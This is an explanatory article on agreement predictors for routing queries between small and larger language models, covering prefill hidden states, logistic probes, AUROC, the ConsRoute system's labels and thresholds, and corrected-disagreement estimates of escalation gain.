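# Predicting, before it answers, whether a small language model will agree with larger models

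## What is being predicted, and at what point in the computation?

A language model is a program that continues text. Small ones, with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), run on a phone or a cheap server. Larger ones need data-centre hardware and usually answer better. Many systems send most queries to a small model and escalate the rest, meaning they send them to a larger model instead. An agreement predictor helps choose which queries to escalate. It uses numbers that the small model computes while processing a query, before it generates any of the answer. From these, it estimates how likely the small model's answer is to match the larger model's, without running the larger model.

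Few studies try to predict, before a small model answers, whether it will agree with larger models, and those few are recent. Many more use the same numbers to predict whether a model's own answer will be correct. Much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating these two predictions as the same.

The motive is cost and delay. Apple announced a family of models in June 2026 that includes a 3-billion-parameter model on the device and larger ones on servers. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConsRoute*, a system that does predict agreement, describe three tiers: typically under 4 billion parameters on the device, 7 to 30 billion on a nearby "edge" server, and more than 30 billion in the cloud. Each step up adds network delay and computation, while each query that stays on the phone draws on its battery and memory. Prices show how wide the gap can be. In September 2026 OpenAI charged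 $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, a hundred times its rates for GPT-6 Luna. By November the newer GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and $40, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. (Customers of such a service cannot see the models' internal numbers, so an agreement predictor needs a small model that the operator runs itself.)

A system could also let the small model finish its answer and then judge whether to keep it, but this makes the user wait for a whole answer that the system may throw away.

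### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-1.7B, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. This model turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 2,048 numbers and passes the vectors through 28 layers in sequence. Each layer updates the vector at every position by bringing in information from other positions (attention) and by a calculation on that position alone.

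A hidden state is the vector at one token and one layer. Qwen3-1.7B produces 29 hidden states per token, counting the vector that enters the first layer, so a 30-token question yields 870. The model converts the last layer's hidden state at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and uses those scores to select the next token. None of the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state has a label such as "hard question" or "unknown name", so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it contains that kind of information.

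### Prefill, decoding and the last prompt token

A language model answers a query in two phases, prefill and decoding (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*). In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, running the full model once for each new token. A long answer can therefore take hundreds of passes.

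Prefill fills the key-value cache, and decoding reads from it. In each attention layer, the model computes two vectors for every token: a key, which it compares with later positions, and a value, which it passes to those positions when the match is strong. These vectors do not change once computed, so the model stores them. Ho and colleagues compare the cache to "a private notebook" that gains one entry per token and that the model rereads in full at every decoding step. Because of the cache, predicting agreement after prefill wastes little work. If the query stays with the small model, decoding can start from the existing cache, as Qiao and colleagues point out. If the query is escalated to a larger model, only the small model's prefill is wasted.

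*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead in a less favourable case, in which a separate model ran prefill only to supply hidden states and wrote nothing. This extra prefill added 0.76% to the dollar cost and 0.79% to the total delay. The predictor estimated which of eleven large models would answer correctly, not which would agree.

Prefill produces a hidden state for every prompt token, and most studies use the last one because these models use causal attention, in which each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. For example, the prompts "Is 2047 a prime number?" and "Is 2047 a leap year?" have identical hidden states at the number, because the words that distinguish them come later. Only the last position can depend on the whole prompt, so Varshney and colleagues treat it as an "operational upper bound" on what any single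 prompt position could contain.

That last token is rarely part of the question, because chat templates add markers after the query to close the user's message and open the reply. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried several of these template tokens and used validation data to choose the best one.

The last hidden state before the model starts writing may contain less information than the upper bound allows. During decoding the model uses the whole cache, so a detail that will decide the answer may be stored in the keys and values of an earlier token and never reach that hidden state.

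### Probes, and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. The commonest kind is logistic. For a hidden state h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each weight by its matching number and adds up the results. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be used as a probability. For one hidden state of Qwen3-1.7B, there are 2,049 numbers to train, compared with 1.7 billion in the model.

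To build an agreement predictor this way, one runs both models on a set of training queries, stores the small model's hidden state h for each, and sets a label y to 1 where the two answers match and 0 where they do not. Training then looks for the w and b that make the sum of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over all the queries as small as possible, which penalises confident mistakes most. The larger model has to answer every training query, but once training is over the predictor needs only h. With different labels the same recipe gives a predictor of something else. Kazei, for example, trained separate probes for whether an answer would be correct and whether a failed answer would be a refusal or a confident error. He first compressed each hidden state to 16 numbers, since with 784 questions and 2,048 inputs a probe can easily fit noise.

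A probe that predicts well shows that the hidden state contains information associated with the label, but not that the model uses this information to produce its answer. Kazei calls that a separate question, and Varshney and colleagues note the same limitation of their own probes.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If the models agree on 51 questions and disagree on 49, there are 51 × 49 = 2,499 pairs of one positive and one negative case, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks about 2,000 of them correctly.

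AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no cutoff. For the same reason, an operator can't use it to find two things they need to know, which are where to set the cutoff for escalation and whether the predicted outcome occurs nine times in ten when the score is 0.9. A high AUROC should also be judged against what a simpler method achieves. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable* (title shortened), a probe on the last prompt token of 444 programming tasks reached 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657.

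*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether the model's own first attempt would pass, so the figure measures correctness rather than agreement with larger models.

### Four targets that are easy to confuse

A probe can fit any label, and the label decides what its score means. Four of them turn up in this field, often under similar names:

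- The small model is right: its answer matches a reference answer. The larger model plays no part.
- The two models agree: their answers are equivalent under a stated test, such as the same final number. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, so ordinary user queries can serve as training data.
- Escalation would help: the small model is wrong and the larger model is right.
- The small model is self-consistent: it repeats the same answer when sampled several times. This involves neither a reference answer nor a second model.

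An invented example with 100 questions shows how the first three differ. Each question has a single correct answer, so two models that are both right always agree.

| Outcome | Questions | Models agree | Small model right | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | yes | yes | changes nothing |
| Only the larger model right | 35 | no | no | helps |
| Only the small model right | 5 | no | yes | hurts |
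| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | yes | no | changes nothing |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9 | no | no | swaps one wrong answer for another |

The models agree on 51 of the 100 questions and the small model is right on 50, but the two sets differ. On 6 questions the models agree and are wrong, and on 5 they disagree although the small model is right, so treating agreement as correctness would misjudge 11 questions. Disagreement is an even less reliable sign that escalation will help. Of the 49 disagreements, escalation helps on 35, hurts on 5 and gains nothing on 9.

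Now suppose that a predictor never errs. If it predicts agreement, the system keeps 51 of the small model's answers and escalates 49 queries. The user always receives the answer that the larger model would have given, mistakes included, so the system matches the larger model's total of 80 right answers with about half as many calls to it. If it instead predicts where escalation would help, the system escalates only 35 queries and gets 85 right, because it also keeps the 5 right answers that only the small model gives.

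Real proportions can be much less favorable. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, ran two Gemma-3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The small model got 37.2% right, the larger one 48.4%, and at least one of them 57.2%. So both were right on 28.4%, only the larger model on 20.0%, only the small model on 8.8%, and neither on 42.8%. From these figures, the rate of agreement could be anywhere from 28.4% to 71.2%, depending on how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

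*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong on a question from the HELM benchmark, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. This rate must depend on the question format, since a question with four options has only three wrong answers, while an open question can have any number.

The meaning of "disagreement" also varies. Varshney and colleagues use it only for questions that some models get right and others get wrong. By that definition, the invented example contains 40 disagreements, not 49, because two different wrong answers count as a shared failure.

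A small model that samples its words at random can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so even "the small model is right" can be defined in more than one way. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems under two definitions of success. The average AUROC was 0.68 when the label came from a single answer, produced by always taking the most likely token, and 0.85 when it came from a majority vote over five samples.

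Self-consistency is the target most easily mistaken for reliability. Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the small Gemma model, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they scattered. This score, which uses no hidden states, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. On the same questions, the AUROC fell to 0.734 for predicting whether escalation would help and to 0.639 for predicting the larger model's errors. It fell because the small model's answers scatter on hard questions whether or not the larger model can solve them.

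The opposite case is a small model that gives the same wrong answer every time. In Kazei's test, Qwen3-1.7B confidently named the wrong man when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger won). A model that gave that wrong name in all ten samples would be perfectly self-consistent, and only a reference answer or a second model could expose the error.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute, whereas a probe on the prefill needs no samples. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that if one answer from the larger Gemma model takes as much compute as twelve from the small one, drawing ten samples and then escalating 56% of queries uses the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per query, compared with 12 for calling the larger model every time. Drawing five samples brought the total just below 12.

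## How does a system turn the small model's prefill into an agreement score?

The simplest agreement predictor is a logistic probe trained on yes-or-no labels. ConsRoute, the three-tier system of Qiao and colleagues, adds an instruction to the query before reading the hidden state, learns from graded labels between 0 and 1, and chooses between the edge and cloud models when it escalates.

For each query, the system works as follows:

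1. It appends a fixed instruction and an end-of-sequence token to the query.
2. The small model runs prefill on the extended query, and the system reads the last layer's hidden state at the end token.
3. A small neural network converts this vector into an agreement score between 0 and 1.
4. The system compares the score with two thresholds, which depend on the kind of query. A score above the higher threshold keeps the query on the device, a score between the two sends it to the edge model, and a lower score sends it to the cloud.

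As with a simpler probe, the expensive work comes before deployment, when all three models have to answer the training queries.

### An instruction that stops in mid-sentence

The small model's input is

x′ = x ∥ p ∥ e,

where x is the query, p the instruction, e the end token, and ∥ means "followed by". The instruction is an unfinished sentence. It begins "The consistency between the small language model and large language model responses" and breaks off after "is" and a colon. To continue such a sentence sensibly, a model needs some estimate of how consistent the answers would be, and the designers hope to find traces of that estimate in the hidden state.

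ConsRoute borrows the end token from embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also use the last layer's hidden state at an appended end token. Zhang and colleagues trained them on about 150 million pairs of texts, and then on 12 million selected pairs, to make that vector informative. ConsRoute leaves the small model unchanged, so it relies on the instruction alone to make the vector informative.

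Other systems read the hidden state elsewhere. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) uses the layer 21 hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of the plain prompt, and reports similar results at other layers. Pishehvar and colleagues' probe combines hidden states from layers 8 to 16 of a small Gemma model. Qiao and colleagues report testing only the last layer.

They did test the instruction on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy figures in this table cover all the answers the system returned, whichever model wrote them.

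| How the system chose a model | Accuracy (%) | Routing delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The small model named a tier outright | 85.79 | 36.2 |
| The small model reasoned in writing, then named a tier | 86.44 | 1,868.2 |
| The network read a hidden state, without the instruction | 82.34 | 20.4 |
| The network read a hidden state, with the instruction | 87.92 | 20.9 |

The instruction added 5.6 points of accuracy and half a millisecond of delay. Without it, the network was less accurate than asking the small model where to send the query. Written reasoning took about 90 times as long as the network with the instruction and was slightly less accurate.

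Two things are missing from this comparison. The table does not give the share of queries that each variant escalated, and a system that escalates more will usually be more accurate, whatever the quality of its predictions. There is also no variant with an unrelated instruction of the same length. The gain may come from the mention of consistency, or merely from giving the model more positions at which to process the query. (The sentence never tells the model that it is itself the "small language model".)

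Asking the small model directly can also work much worse than it did here. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small model's direct estimates of whether it would answer correctly were "highly inaccurate". The paper's system uses a trained copy of the model to make these estimates instead, though they are estimates of correctness rather than of agreement with larger models.

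### Which cached entries can the small model reuse?

Because of the instruction, the small model can decode directly from only the query's part of the extended query's key-value cache. Qiao and colleagues do not make this distinction when they state that the model can decode directly from the extended query's cache.

For a 30-token query, the instruction adds about 18 tokens and the end token adds one, so each layer's cache has about 49 entries. Under causal attention, the first 30 entries depend only on the query. The system must delete the rest before the model answers. Otherwise, the model would write its answer as a continuation of a remark about consistency, after a token that marks the end of a text.

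After the system cuts the cache back to the query, the model must process the few template tokens that open its reply before it can start decoding. The paper does not describe this step. It takes only one short pass, so it hardly weakens the case for the method, but an implementation that skipped it would change the small model's answers.

For a query that stays on the device, only the network and the added tokens cause extra delay.

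### The network and what it can learn

The network is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of weighted sums with simple non-linear functions in between. It has 5 million parameters, about 0.3% as many as the 1.7-billion-parameter small model. One of the routers that Qiao and colleagues compare it with needs a separate text encoder of 110 million parameters on the device. Writing h for the hidden state at the end token and f for the network, the predicted score is Ŝ = f(h), and training minimises the squared error

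(Ŝ − S)²

over the training queries, where S is the agreement label.

The network sees the query's hidden state but neither answer. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a fundamental limitation of routers that read only the query. The label depends on what the models wrote, so such a router can at best learn how labels are distributed for similar queries. If it is trained with squared error, its best prediction is the average of those labels. A score of 0.7 may therefore come from queries whose labels are all near 0.7, or from an even mixture of labels at 0.4 and 1.

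### Labelling agreement between free-text answers

The result now depends on S. When both answers are numbers or option letters, one can check whether they match, but free text is harder to compare. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example in which an exact match counts a model's answer, "the FBI", as different from the reference answer, "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Counting shared words also fails when two phrases have none in common. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" score zero this way.

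A common remedy is to turn each answer into an embedding and measure the angle between the two vectors. This gives a graded similarity, not the probability that the answers mean the same thing. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, the average similarity to the reference answer was 0.695 for answers that a judge model accepted and 0.284 for those it rejected. When the models had to reconstruct the wording of a test question, the averages were 0.571 and 0.431. A cutoff of 0.6 would suit the first task but reject a typical correct answer in the second. *Robusto-2* (2026) adds that low similarity can mean either that two answers make opposite claims or that they are about different things. It instead uses a judge model that first decides whether the answers are comparable, and only then whether they agree.

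Logical entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers are equivalent if each entails the other. A specialised classifier or a general language model can make this judgement, but the test can fail when answers include extra detail. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small model for the capital of Australia, several samples named Canberra and then added invented history or statistics. The short answer does not entail the additions, so the test treated nearly unanimous answers as all disagreeing. Extracting the short answer before the comparison solved this. *Revisiting NLI* (2025) instead requires only that the model's answer entail the reference, which allows added context but would also let a false addition through.

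*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with the judgement of a person who sorted answers by meaning, using 131 short questions with 100 answers each. Two-way entailment agreed with the person on 80 to 89% of answer pairs. Methods that group embeddings agreed on 60 to 82%, depending on their settings. So even the better tests mislabel at least one pair in ten when answers are only a few words long, and a predictor trained on their labels inherits these errors.

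Where answers can be executed, wording need not matter. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, compare final answers in mathematics, but for database queries they compare what the queries return, and for programs, how the programs behave on hidden unit tests. For software agents, two actions agree if they call the same function with the same arguments. These tests are objective, though they can be strict: two different actions may both be sensible next steps. (The predictors of Noorani and colleagues are not limited to prefill, since they also read the small model's finished answer.)

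A system can also measure agreement without generating a second answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) passes the first model's answer through a second model once and records the probability the second model assigns to each token. Low probability counts as disagreement. This takes little compute, but a correct answer with unusual phrasing could also get a low probability.

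The choice of measure affects routing as well as labelling. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, had several small models answer each question and passed it to a large model when the answers diverged, as measured by word overlap or embeddings. With 40% of the large model's computation, the best such system reached 84.3% on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, against 82.3% for the best system using token probabilities. On TriviaQA, where models give short answers from memory, it reached 75.0%, against 77.6% for token probabilities.

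### Why ConsRoute uses a reranker

Earlier routers mostly gave each answer a quality score and used the difference between the scores as the label, which avoided comparing the texts. Qiao and colleagues object that two answers can score equally well and still differ in meaning. Suppose a user asks how long a guarantee lasts, and one model writes "12 months" and the other "24 months", both fluently. A reward model, which scores how good an answer seems, might give each 0.8. The difference would be zero, so the label would mark the small model as able to replace the larger one.

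ConsRoute compares the answers directly instead, with a reranker called Qwen3-Reranker-4B. Search engines use rerankers to put retrieved documents in order of relevance. According to Zhang and colleagues, who built this one, it receives an instruction, a search query and a document in a single prompt, and its score is the weight it gives to "yes" as the next token, relative to "no". Qiao and colleagues feed it the two models' answers:

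SIM = f_rank(y_s, y_l),

where y_s is the small model's answer and y_l the larger model's.

This is a new use for a reranker, which is trained to judge relevance rather than equivalence. A document that denies a claim can be highly relevant to it. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes this problem in search models that compare separately computed vectors. A reranker processes both texts together and may do better, but its training does not require it to distinguish agreement from denial.

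Qiao and colleagues had people label how consistent the two answers in each pair were, then plotted three signals against these labels: the difference in reward-model scores, the difference in BartScore (which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it), and the reranker's similarity score. The reranker's scores followed the human labels most closely.

That comparison is slightly unfair as a test of the quality scores, because a difference in quality is meant to show whether escalation would improve the answer. If two models write different but equally good travel plans, a difference of zero is correct for that purpose. In a second, more informative test, Qiao and colleagues trained the same network on each of the three kinds of label and compared the resulting routing. With the reranker's labels, the system reached a given accuracy with less delay and at lower cost.

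### A label that mixes agreement with escalation gain

SIM is only half of the label. The other half, AUG, comes from one of two sources. If a query has no reference answer, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reads the query and both answers and estimates, from 0 to 1, how far they convey the same meaning. If there is a reference answer, a rule applies: AUG is 0 when the small model is wrong and the larger one is right, and 1 in every other case. The label is

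S = α · SIM + (1 − α) · AUG.

Qiao and colleagues describe their final label as the average of the two parts, which makes α = 0.5.

The rule tests whether escalation would turn a wrong answer into a right one, not whether the models agree. The similarity values below are invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

| Small model | Larger model | SIM | AUG | Label S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
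| Wrong | Right | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |

Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ only in the last line, and a reranker can easily rate them as similar, so a wrong answer from the small model may still get a SIM of 0.8. The answers disagree, so AUG's lower label of 0.40 is more accurate. In the bottom row, AUG makes the label less accurate. The models gave two different wrong answers, but their label is 0.70, well above the label for the near-identical solutions.

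With α = 0.5, the label S is at most 0.5 when AUG is 0 and at least 0.5 when AUG is 1. Similarity only determines where S falls within that half of the scale. So for queries with reference answers, the "consistency" label mainly measures escalation gain.

This makes sense for routing, since there is no point in paying to run a larger model that would only give a different wrong answer. But as a result, a high Ŝ can mean either that the larger model would give the same answer or that neither model can solve the problem.

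The label's meaning also changes from one query to the next. When two models give different wrong answers to a query with a reference answer, the rule sets the label to 0.70, but without one, DeepSeek-V3 would presumably give them a low AUG. One network learns from both kinds of label. The rule probably supplied most of them, because the training queries come from *RouterBench* (2024), a collection of existing test sets. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) divides RouterBench into 64 tasks, of which 57 belong to the multiple-choice exam MMLU and only one, MT-Bench, consists of conversation.

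Escalation gain is also hard to predict from the small model alone. The label Pishehvar and colleagues use for whether escalation would help is the exact complement of AUG. Their results showed that a small model's uncertainty does not separate questions neither model can solve from questions only the larger model can solve, yet AUG puts these two groups at opposite ends of its scale. To tell them apart, a predictor needs signs of what the larger model can do, such as the question's topic or type.

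Some evidence suggests that hidden states carry such signs. Pishehvar and colleagues tested Gemma models of 270 million and 4 billion parameters on arithmetic problems. They used the scatter of the small model's sampled answers to predict whether escalation would help, with an AUROC of 0.733. Adding a hidden-state probe raised the AUROC to 0.848, and constraining the probe's weights more strongly raised it to 0.895. The test set had only 26 questions, so these figures are very uncertain.

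### One score for two larger models

ConsRoute has two larger models, so each training query gets two labels: S_edge compares the small model with the edge model, and S_cloud compares it with the cloud model. The system then merges them,

S_fused = β · S_cloud + (1 − β) · S_edge,

and the network learns to predict only S_fused.

Merging the labels loses the information needed to choose between the edge and the cloud. The table uses invented values of β = 0.5, a SIM of 0.9 for matching answers and 0.3 for differing ones, and thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3. All wrong answers in the table differ from one another.

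| Models that are right | S_edge | S_cloud | S_fused | Query goes to | Cheapest right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | small | small |
| Edge and cloud | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | cloud | edge |
| Only cloud | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 | edge | cloud |
| Only edge | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.40 | edge | edge |
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | small | none |

When only the two larger models are right, the small model differs from both, so the merged label is at its lowest and the query goes to the cloud, although the edge model would have been enough. When only the cloud model is right, the rule gives S_edge a high value, which raises the merged label and sends the query to the edge model, which gets it wrong. The scores therefore put these two cases in the wrong order. No pair of thresholds can fix this, because a lower score always sends the query to a larger model. No value of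 β below 1 can fix it either.

How much this matters depends on how often each case occurs. If the edge model is nearly as good as the cloud model, few queries need the cloud, and lowering the bottom threshold would keep most traffic at the edge but misroute those few. Giving the network two outputs, one for each larger model, would avoid the problem with almost no extra computation.

### Thresholds for each kind of query

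Qiao and colleagues argue that a loose match is acceptable for casual open-ended questions but risky in mathematics, so they set a separate pair of thresholds for each group of queries. They form the groups by running K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, on the training queries' hidden states, which the network also takes as input. A new query gets the thresholds of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

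Within each cluster, the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ (with τ₁ > τ₂) should make the following utility as large as possible:

U = λ₁ · accuracy − λ₂ · latency − λ₃ · cost.

The operator chooses the three weights λ. Accuracy is the share of the cluster's queries that the system would answer correctly with these thresholds. An answer is correct if it exactly matches the reference answer or, when there is no reference answer, if a language model judges it correct.

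The system uses Bayesian optimisation to find good thresholds. It tries a pair of thresholds on the cluster's training queries and records U. It then fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the results so far, which estimates U for every untried pair, with a margin of uncertainty. It next tries the pair with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. After a fixed number of trials, it keeps the best pair. The same procedure can continue after deployment, using feedback on live queries. Qiao and colleagues also tried it on a stream of queries whose mix drifted over time.

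On the programming problems of HumanEval, a higher weight on accuracy moved queries from the device and the edge to the cloud, and the system answered more queries correctly. When the simulated network became slow, the thresholds shifted to keep more queries on the device, so the same score could lead to a different decision than it would on a fast network.

This flexibility makes it harder to judge the score itself. If the network had learned only the topic and gave every query in a cluster the same score, the optimiser could still send whole clusters to whichever model served them best. The system would then route reasonably well without predicting agreement for any single query. The experiments do not include the natural comparison, a router that uses only the clusters.

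### What the tests measured

In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B ran on a laptop-class processor and graphics card, Qwen3-14B on one server card and Qwen3-32B on two. The training data were about 36,500 RouterBench queries in English and Chinese. Qiao and colleagues tested the system on MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MT-Bench, with simulated network delays.

The ConsRoute paper reports that its system reached at least 95% of the cloud model's performance with 60 to 65% of its latency and about 70% of its cost. Two earlier routers, RouteLLM and MixLLM, typically needed 70 to 85% of the cloud model's latency for similar accuracy. The abstract gives savings of nearly 40% for both latency and cost. The detailed results match that figure for latency but imply a cost saving of about 30%.

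The percentages are ambiguous in the text. They could be shares of the cloud model's accuracy, or positions on the scale used in the plots, where 0 is using only the small model and 100 is using only the cloud model. If the small model gets 70% of questions right and the cloud model 90%, a figure of 95% means 85.5% accuracy on the first reading and 89% on the second. Cost is the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of generated tokens. Prefill generates no tokens, so this measure leaves out the small model's wasted prefill on escalated queries.

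Most of the test material also came from benchmarks used in training. RouterBench contains MMLU, GSM8K and MT-Bench, and for the main results the paper does not say how it separated training from test queries. RouterBench does not include HumanEval, but it does include MBPP, another set of programming problems.

Qiao and colleagues also used HumanEval to test the system with parts removed. The simplest version used the reranker's similarity alone as its label and one pair of thresholds for all queries. Adding AUG to the label improved the trade-off between performance and expense, and adding separate thresholds for each cluster improved it again. The gain from AUG is hard to attribute to better prediction of agreement, because AUG adds information about which model is right.

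A further test used models from three developers, with Llama-3.2-3B on the device, Qwen3-14B at the edge and DeepSeek-V3 in the cloud. On GSM8K, the trade-offs were comparable to those with three Qwen3 models, so the small model does not need to come from the same family as the larger ones, at least for school mathematics. Changing models does require new training, because a different small model has different hidden states and a different larger model gives different answers, which change the labels. Soiffer and colleagues consider this repeated retraining a main drawback of learned routers.

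These results all describe the routing. Qiao and colleagues report no average error on new queries, correlation with the labels or AUROC for the agreement score itself. They used human judgements of consistency to check the reranker, which receives both answers, but did not do the same for the network, which has to work without them. The paper has no limitations section, and its conclusion lists only wider applications, richer signals for adaptation and larger real-world trials as future work.

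## Does agreement with a larger model mean that the answer can be kept?

If the small and larger models agree, escalating to the larger model returns the same answer at a higher cost, so a system can keep the small model's answer even if it is wrong. If they disagree, escalation may correct a wrong answer, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another. Whether a query is worth escalating therefore depends on the escalation gain, which is the larger model's chance of being right minus the small model's.

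In October 2026 Noorani and colleagues proved that the best routing rule depends only on this gain. They then showed how to use disagreement to approximate the gain without correct answers to learn from.

### The best rule for escalation

Suppose that the small model has written one answer, a. Let q(a) be the probability that a is correct, and t the probability that the larger model would answer correctly. The escalation gain is

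Δ = t − q(a).

If the system keeps every answer, its expected accuracy is the average of q(a). Escalating a query changes the expected number of right answers by that query's Δ. An operator who can escalate up to 20% of queries should therefore choose the 20% with the largest Δ, leaving out any query whose Δ is negative. This is the same as escalating whenever Δ exceeds a threshold τ, which is zero or higher and depends on the budget.

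Ranking questions by the small model's chance of being right can give a quite different order from ranking them by how much the larger model would help. For example, the small model might have a 10% chance of being right on one question and the larger model 15%, while on another question their chances are 50% and 95%. A system that escalates the least reliable answers would begin with the 10% question, which raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 percentage points, although escalating the other question would raise it by 45.

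Earlier work established this rule for a single answer, and the new theorem extends it to a small model that samples several. The system keeps the sample most likely to be correct, and Δ compares the larger model with that sample. More samples raise the chance that one of them is right, but each extra sample raises it by less, so the system should plan another only while the expected improvement exceeds its cost.

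### Replacing correctness with disagreement

Neither q(a) nor t is available without correct answers. To remove them, write s(y) for the probability that the larger model gives the answer y, and q(y) for the probability that y is correct. The larger model is right when it gives some answer y and y is correct. Adding up over all possible answers gives

t = Σ s(y) · q(y).

This line treats the larger model's answer and the correct answer as independent once the query is fixed. That holds automatically when a query has one definite correct answer. Putting the sum into the formula for the gain gives

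Δ = Σ s(y) · q(y) − q(a).

Now comes the one approximation. The true probabilities q are unknown, so the larger model's own answer distribution s takes their place in both terms:

Δ ≈ Σ s(y)² − s(a).

The rest is exact. The larger model disagrees with the small model's answer with probability D = 1 − s(a). Two independent samples from the larger model match with probability Σ s(y)², so its self-disagreement is G = 1 − Σ s(y)². Therefore

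Σ s(y)² − s(a) = (1 − G) − (1 − D) = D − G.

Noorani and colleagues call D − G "corrected disagreement". A developer can estimate D and G by sampling answers from the two models and comparing them.

### Three worked cases

Suppose the larger model answers 12 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, and the small model has answered 15. Then D = 0.9 and G = 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, so the score is 0.72 and the query is a strong candidate for escalation.

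The true gain on this question is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 if 12 is correct and 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 if 15 is correct, so it is not 0.72 in either case. But 0.72 is the average gain across many such questions if the larger model's favourite answer is correct nine times in ten and the other answer once in ten: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.72. For ranking queries, it is therefore enough that the larger model is calibrated, even if it is sometimes wrong. Calibrated means that answers it gives with probability 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time.

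Next, suppose the larger model gives each of five answers with probability 0.2, and the small model gives one of the five. Then D = 0.8 and G = 1 − 5 × 0.2² = 0.8, so the score is 0. Disagreement alone would rank this query almost as high as the previous one, 0.8 against 0.9. The correction removes that high ranking because replacing one guess with another gains nothing.

(The correction assumes that the larger model samples its answers. If it always takes the most likely token, it gives the same answer every time and G is zero, however unsure the model was.)

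In the last case, the small model is right, and the larger model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.95 and the right one with probability 0.05. Then D = 0.95, G = 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095, and the score is 0.855. The true gain is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, so the score is off by 1.805, and the largest possible error is 2. We can't distinguish this case from the first by looking at the generated answers, because in both the larger model nearly always gives one answer and the small model gives another.

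Larger models are often wrong in this consistent way on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of the runs. That answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, compared with 52% of all runs, so the model's self-consistency was almost worthless as a sign of correctness. The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini repeated itself less often on the same questions, and its repeated answers were wrong 36% of the time. Self-consistency and correctness were positively related in all twelve pairings of a model and a benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

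Escalating to a consistently wrong larger model does the most harm when the small model is right. On hard questions, the small model will more often be wrong too, but with a different answer. The score is then just as high, but the true gain from escalating is close to zero, so escalation wastes money without making the answer worse.

### What the experiments found

To train their predictors, Noorani and colleagues sampled several answers from each model for every training query. Suppose the larger model answers "12" nine times and "15" once. If the small model's answer is "15", the label for D is 0.9, because nine of the ten answers differ from it. The label for G is the share of pairs of larger-model answers that differ, here 9 of 45, or 0.2. Two probes learn to predict these labels from the small model's hidden states.

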